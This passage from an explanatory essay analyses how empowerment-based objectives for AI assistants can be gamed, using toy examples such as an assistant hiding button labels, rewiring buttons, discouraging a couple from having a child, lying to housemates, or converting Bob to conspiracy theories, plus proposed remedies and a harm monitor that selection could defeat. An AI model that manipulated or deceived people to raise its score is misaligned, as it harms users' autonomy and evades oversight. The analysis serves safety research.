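The two cases differ in goal revelation, which is 3 bits with labels and 0 without them. Without labels, all 3 bits are what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal-blind influence, which comes from variation in the person's actions that their goal does not explain.

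Real people would eventually stop pressing at random. Someone who remembers which buttons they have tried finds the kitchen after 4.5 presses on average. If the recorded state includes the buttons they have tried, those presses score 10.7 bits in total (without discounting). After that, the person is predictable again and further presses add nothing. Hiding the labels therefore raises the assistant's score only until the person learns the buttons. The assistant can keep raising it by rewiring the buttons each time the person has learned them, as long as the recorded state includes the current wiring.

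### Steering people whose habits are fixed

Even if the assistant cannot change what the person would do in any given state, it can still affect which states they reach. Effective empowerment adds up influence over the whole interaction, so the assistant can raise its score by steering the person towards states where they act erratically.

A person who always wants the kitchen might choose Boltzmann-rationally with β = 5 in the morning and β = 1 late at night, when they are tired. In the morning they open the kitchen 95% of the time and score 0.39 bits. At night they open it 28% of the time and score 2.88 bits. An assistant can therefore gain about 2.5 bits by delaying a decision until midnight, though the panel is the same at both hours and the person's policy, which includes their nightly tiredness, never changes. Individual power is instead higher in the morning, at 2.87 bits compared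 with −0.68 at night for ζ = 2.

The two-part split compares a state only with itself, so it cannot detect changes in the mix of states that the person passes through over a whole interaction. A designer who checks only for altered habits will miss this third source of change.

An assistant might even raise its score without changing the panel, the person or the states they visit. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that both parties see the same state, and warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could exploit the objective. For example, the score for the person who goes to the study on Mondays and the kitchen on Tuesdays would rise from zero to 1 bit if the assistant turned its camera away from the calendar.

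### Opposing commitments

An assistant scored on capacity over time can also raise its score by changing what the person decides. The capacity of a single state doesn't depend on the person's behaviour, but their decisions partly determine which state comes next.

The standard example is a couple who give up holiday destinations when they have a child. Suppose each year they can visit one of eight places or start a family, which makes nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits. With a child, they can reach only two of the eight places, or 1 bit. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, keeping the choice open forever totals 31.7 bits, and life with a child totals 10. The assistant therefore has an incentive to preserve the couple's option to have a child but discourage them from using it.

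If the assistant could lower the chance that the couple decide to have a child this year by ten percentage points, it would gain 0.1 × 0.9 × (31.7 − 10), or about 2 bits. Quadrupling their choice of destinations for a year would gain it about the same. It could make them less likely to decide to have a child by dissuading them or by filling their calendar, without removing an option. The definition of capacity doesn't count either as interference.

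The other measures give different results for the couple. If they go to the same lake every summer, and can still go there with a child, effective empowerment over their holidays is zero with or without a child, so the assistant has no reason to object. If they choose a new place each year, it objects much as a capacity maximiser would. Under individual power, a goal counts as reached once the person has it, so the family is still counted. But the total falls from nine goals to three, or from 3.17 bits to 1.58.

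The researchers list this conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. As with the good dinner, a longer horizon does not help when the commitment never leads to enough new options to make up for those it removes.

### Useful falsehoods

An assistant scored on individual power lowers its score by hiding labels, but it can raise its score by lying. Heitzig and Potham think their assistant might mislead people about one another in coordination problems and dilemmas, where people who know the truth may reach an outcome that is worse for everyone.

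Two housemates share a kitchen. They can cook any of eight dishes if both shop, and any of four if only one does. Each dislikes shopping and will go only when convinced that the other won't. If they know each other's plans, one shops and the other stays at home, and each has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of individual power. If the assistant instead tells each of them that the other refuses to go, both believe it and shop, so both beliefs are false, and each has 3 bits. With ξ = 1, the combined score rises from 1 bit to 2.

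Some people would forgive this lie, and Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such effects are undesirable when they raise everyone's power. But the housemates have lost the chance to decide, knowing the facts, whether eight dishes are worth two shopping trips, and no term in the score measures that loss.

The assistant can plan deceptions like this because the human policy in Heitzig and Potham's method includes a model of how people adapt to what the assistant has already done. Without that model the assistant would be a poor teacher, but the model also lets it predict which false statement would have the best effect.

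### Teaching raises the score too

A rule against every behaviour change would stop an assistant from teaching the other six buttons to someone who knows only two of the eight, even though that is the most useful thing it could do for them. The table compares three ways of changing a person at a panel. The panel's wiring stays the same in all three, so its capacity does too.

| What the assistant does | Effective empowerment | Individual power (ζ = 2) | Gets the room they want |
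|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the buttons for someone who knows two of them and is equally likely to want any room | 1.06 → 3 bits | 1 → 3 bits | 25% → 100% |
| Removes the labels for someone who only wants the kitchen | 0 → 3 bits | 3 → −3 bits | 100% → 12.5% |
| Persuades someone who only wanted the kitchen to want a different room each day | 0 → 3 bits | 3 → 3 bits | 100% → 100% |

All three gains in effective empowerment come entirely from the behaviour part, so we can use the split to detect that the assistant has shaped the person, but not to distinguish teaching from manipulation. Effective empowerment also ranks the three cases badly, because the useful lesson produces the smallest gain.

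Individual power gives the right result in the first two rows. In the third, persuading the person doesn't change the score, because individual power already counts all eight rooms whether or not the person wants them. This is an advantage over effective empowerment, which gives the assistant the same reason an advertiser has to influence what people want. But individual power doesn't penalize persuasion either, so it offers little protection if the assistant has some other reason to persuade people.

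Individual power is also the same whether the assistant teaches a person the buttons or presses the right button whenever they ask, since they can reach all eight rooms either way. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the assistant assume that it may at some point start acting at random, or even against people's power. In a simpler version, the assistant assumes a 10% chance that it will stop working. A person who depends on it for six of the rooms then has log₂(2 + 6 × 0.9²) = 2.78 bits, compared with 3 bits for someone who has learned the buttons, so the assistant prefers to teach.

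### People and interfaces that adapt to each other

The experiments that come closest to measuring these effects in real users involve interfaces that translate a person's signals into actions. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train such an interface without feedback, a list of tasks or examples of correct translations. They relied on the assumption that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, such as a shuffled keyboard.

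Their score adds two quantities. Let x be the person's command, s the current state and s′ the next one:

I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

The second term on the left is one-step effective empowerment, which is just as high for a shuffled keyboard as for a normal one. The first term is high when the situation predicts the command, as it does when people know what they are doing. Reddy and colleagues noticed that predictability alone would be a dangerous target, because an interface could make commands predictable by frustrating the user until they gave the same one every time. Their score therefore also requires commands to vary between situations.

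The new score improves on effective empowerment, but only in some cases. Suppose a person wants a different room at each of eight hours of the day. With a labelled panel, the first term is 3 bits and the second is zero. Without labels the values swap, so the totals are equal. If the panel also has eight dead buttons, a person without labels wastes half their presses and their total falls to 2.5 bits, while the total with labels stays at 3. The new score is then higher with labels, whereas effective empowerment is 2.5 bits higher without them. If the person wants the kitchen at every hour, though, both terms are zero with labels, and the new score is still higher without them.

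Reddy and colleagues first checked their score against 540,000 time steps of data from earlier studies, in which people used eye gaze to type or control a simulated robot arm, or played Lunar Lander with a keyboard. The data covered five sets of tasks with 12 participants each. The score predicted how well people did in four of the five sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. In all five, people did best with the interface that had the highest average score.

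One of the Lunar Lander sets at first gave a strong negative correlation between the score and the true results. Its assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the flight. The correlation became positive when the researchers measured influence over the final state. But they worked out how far ahead to measure by comparing the score with the true results. A designer who doesn't know the user's task could not do this, and the researchers call that the main limit on the method's generality.

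In the second study, 12 people used a mouse to steer a cursor to a target while the interface rotated the direction of their movements by an unknown angle. Each person tried five random rotations, for ten attempts each, and up to 30 rotations that the algorithm chose to maximise the score. After half an hour of training or less, the resulting interfaces were much better than the random ones, and the rank correlation between score and performance was 0.87.

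The algorithm tended to settle on a rotation near 0° or 180°. A 180° rotation is like holding the mouse upside down, but people found it easy to reverse their movements. One participant reported imagining "the opposite" of their usual movement, and called 90° the hardest. So the algorithm had found interfaces that people could adapt to, and in some cases they had to change how they moved the mouse.

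Performance also improved within each block of ten attempts with a fixed rotation, so part of the measured gain was the person's learning. Participants agreed more strongly that the system improved when the algorithm chose the rotations (5.83 out of 7) than when the rotations were random (3.33). They rated their own improvement highly in both conditions (6.08 and 5.58). Neither that difference nor the difference in how much they felt in control (4.92 and 4.08) was significant.

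The third study is closer to a demonstration, with one expert participant, Reddy himself. He learned to play Lunar Lander with hand gestures over 200 games while the algorithm adjusted the eight numbers that turned gestures into thrust. He came to avoid most crashes and sometimes landed. The final interface had no gesture for firing the left thruster alone, and he flew in a way that did not need one.

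These studies show how quickly people adapt, but they do not separate the person's contribution from the interface's. Data from the older gaze-typing experiment could have helped, because participants used a fixed interface, then an adaptive one, then the fixed one again. Comparing the first and last phases would show how much the person had changed, but Reddy and colleagues treated the phases as separate points in one correlation.

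More recent evidence that assistants change people, such as the studies of programmers' skills and of conversations with Claude, comes from systems not trained on empowerment.

### Rewards that an AI can influence

This difficulty also arises for assistants that learn what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study such assistants without the usual assumption that people's wants stay fixed. In their model, a person's reward function can change over time, and the assistant's actions can change it. By their definition, an assistant influences a person if the person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the assistant had done nothing.

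In the main example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first and rates it at −100, but once he becomes a believer, he rates the same content at +100. An assistant that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because two steps at +100 outweigh one at −100.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions, where the change is permanent and the world is deterministic. If the long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, an assistant with a long enough horizon will always cause the change. The same reasoning applies to effective empowerment, with habits in place of rewards, because it needs only a score that depends on the person's current condition. Someone the assistant has permanently confused adds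 3 bits per press to the score, while someone who knows the panel and wants only the kitchen adds none.

Shortening the horizon rules out slow forms of influence and makes those that sacrifice reward early on less worthwhile, but it does not solve the problem because it also hides long-term harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it.

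They then compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts, such as that of the person's present self, their first self, their last self, or the self they would have become without the AI. All eight either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be very useful. The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they prove that the failures are possible but not how common they are. They also show that one can retell an example so that the influence seems welcome without changing the mathematics. The formal structure alone may therefore not be enough to determine which influence is legitimate.

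One of the eight objectives sorts the three changes at the panel correctly. It permits only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction. Labelling the buttons passes because labels never make the person less likely to get the room they want, whichever room that is. Removing the labels fails. Persuading the kitchen-lover to want other rooms also fails, because by their original standard they now spend seven days out of eight in the wrong place. But the test requires the reward function of every version of the person. That is more than goal inference requires, and empowerment was meant to make even goal inference unnecessary. The test is also very conservative. In Bob's case only inaction passes, and the same would often be true when people change their minds about something important.

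### Holding behaviour fixed

The simplest remedy specific to effective empowerment is to count only the part of the score change that comes from the channel. The designer records the person's behaviour before the assistant arrives and scores every later channel with that fixed policy. The assistant then gains nothing by hiding the labels, but still gains 0.47 bits by repairing a faulty wire.

Ellis and colleagues have something like this in practice, because their coding assistant learns only from finished programs. Its suggestions during training cannot alter the text it learns from, so training cannot reward it for making programmers more predictable. This protection is lost if the next version learns from programs that people wrote with the first version's help, because those programs already reflect the first version's influence.

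Freezing the policy removes any reward for teaching. Labelling six unfamiliar buttons adds nothing to the assistant's score if the person never presses them under the frozen policy. The policy can also become outdated. If the person later learns on their own to use the library button, the assistant can let that button fail without losing any score. Updating the policy every month would fix this, but an assistant that plans beyond the end of the month then gains by shaping the behaviour that the next update will capture. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining on a person's stated preferences, which may by then reflect the system's influence.

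An assistant can still change the person when the standard is frozen. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that follows Derek's original wishes pushes him into it and keeps him there. Using a frozen record of someone's habits can likewise lead an assistant to change that person as a side effect. Because the score still adds up over time, the assistant can also raise it by steering the person to states where the record shows them acting erratically.

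The choice of which behaviour to hold fixed when measuring influence also affects other people. Yang and colleagues computed the user's influence on the assumption that the bystander moves at random. They explain that this gave their empowerment-maximising assistant little reason to freeze the bystander when it gained the ability to. The score already allowed for the bystander's movements, so they did not count as interference. The assumption protected the bystander, though it was not chosen for that purpose.

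### Removing the incentive to influence

A more refined method lets the person change but gives the assistant no credit for the change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this method to "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs may be delicate in this sense, and their habits seem to be too.

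To score an action, the designer compares it with a default action, such as doing nothing. The calculation follows the effects of the action on everything except the delicate part, which it sets to whatever it would have been under the default:

score of action a = return after a, with habits as they would have been after the default action

Hiding the labels therefore scores zero for the person who wants the kitchen, because the calculation assumes they keep pressing the right button. Unlike the frozen record, the comparison restarts from the person's current habits at each step, so an assistant scored this way would maintain the library button once the person had learned to use it.

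Farquhar and colleagues note that the method removes the assistant's incentive to control the delicate part without giving it a reason to leave that part alone, so the assistant may still change people as a side effect of doing something else. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a delicate but stable part to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives careless handling.

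Habits may not be very robust. In the cursor study, people changed how they used the mouse within ten attempts. The assistant's side effects at one step also become the starting point for the next, so the assistant would never be penalised for a slow drift.

The calculation is also hard to carry out because, beyond a single step, no experiment can identify these path-specific effects. A designer can observe a person with labels or a person without them, but not a person without labels who keeps the habits of someone who has them. The designer therefore again needs a model of the person, in this case a causal model of how habits form. As with the frozen record, the assistant also has no incentive to teach.

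### A penalty on false beliefs

For individual power, Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty for the divergence between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the assistant's model predicts. This should discourage the assistant from lying about other people and encourage it to share what it expects them to do.

In the housemates example, each believes that the other will certainly stay at home, but both go shopping. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that never exceeds 1 bit, is therefore 1 bit for each of them and 2 bits in total. The lie adds 1 bit of combined power, so it lowers the assistant's score once the penalty's weight exceeds one half. Above that weight, the housemates know the truth and have four dishes.

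The penalty has gaps. It compares people's beliefs with the assistant's model, so if the model is wrong, the assistant raises its score by persuading everyone of the same mistake. It covers only beliefs about other people, so it misses false beliefs about what the buttons do, for example. It also misses statements that become true because people believe them. Suppose two neighbours can lift a heavy shutter only together, and each will come only if the other does. If the assistant tells each that the other is coming, both come, and neither belief is false by the time anyone checks. To apply the penalty, the assistant would also have to know what people believe, which is hardly easier to observe than what they want.

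### Monitoring without training on the monitor

Another option is to keep the objective and monitor for harm using Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' second lower bound on goal revelation, which compares how often people's goals come about (p) with chance (q). If the person is equally likely to want any of the eight rooms, then with the labels on, p is 1, q is 1/8, and the bound is 3 bits. With the labels removed, p is also 1/8 and the bound is zero. Effective empowerment is 3 bits in both cases, so the bound can be used to detect harm that the assistant's own score does not reflect.

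A company can easily break the advice not to train on this floor by accident if it discards every assistant that fails the monitor and trains new ones until one passes. This selects for assistants that pass, some of which may do so for the wrong reason, though the selection is weaker with fewer attempts. The monitor also raises no alarm when the assistant has persuaded the person to want a different room each day, since that person always gets the room they want.

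The gaze-typing experiment suggests a way to detect persuasion. The person uses the original panel without the assistant, once before it arrives and again some weeks later. The panel is the same both times, so any difference in what they press comes from a change in the person. Someone the assistant has taught will open rooms they couldn't open before, and someone who has come to depend on it will do the same or worse. Someone whose wants have changed will press different buttons. Only they can say whether they are glad of the change, and after his conversion Bob would say he was glad.
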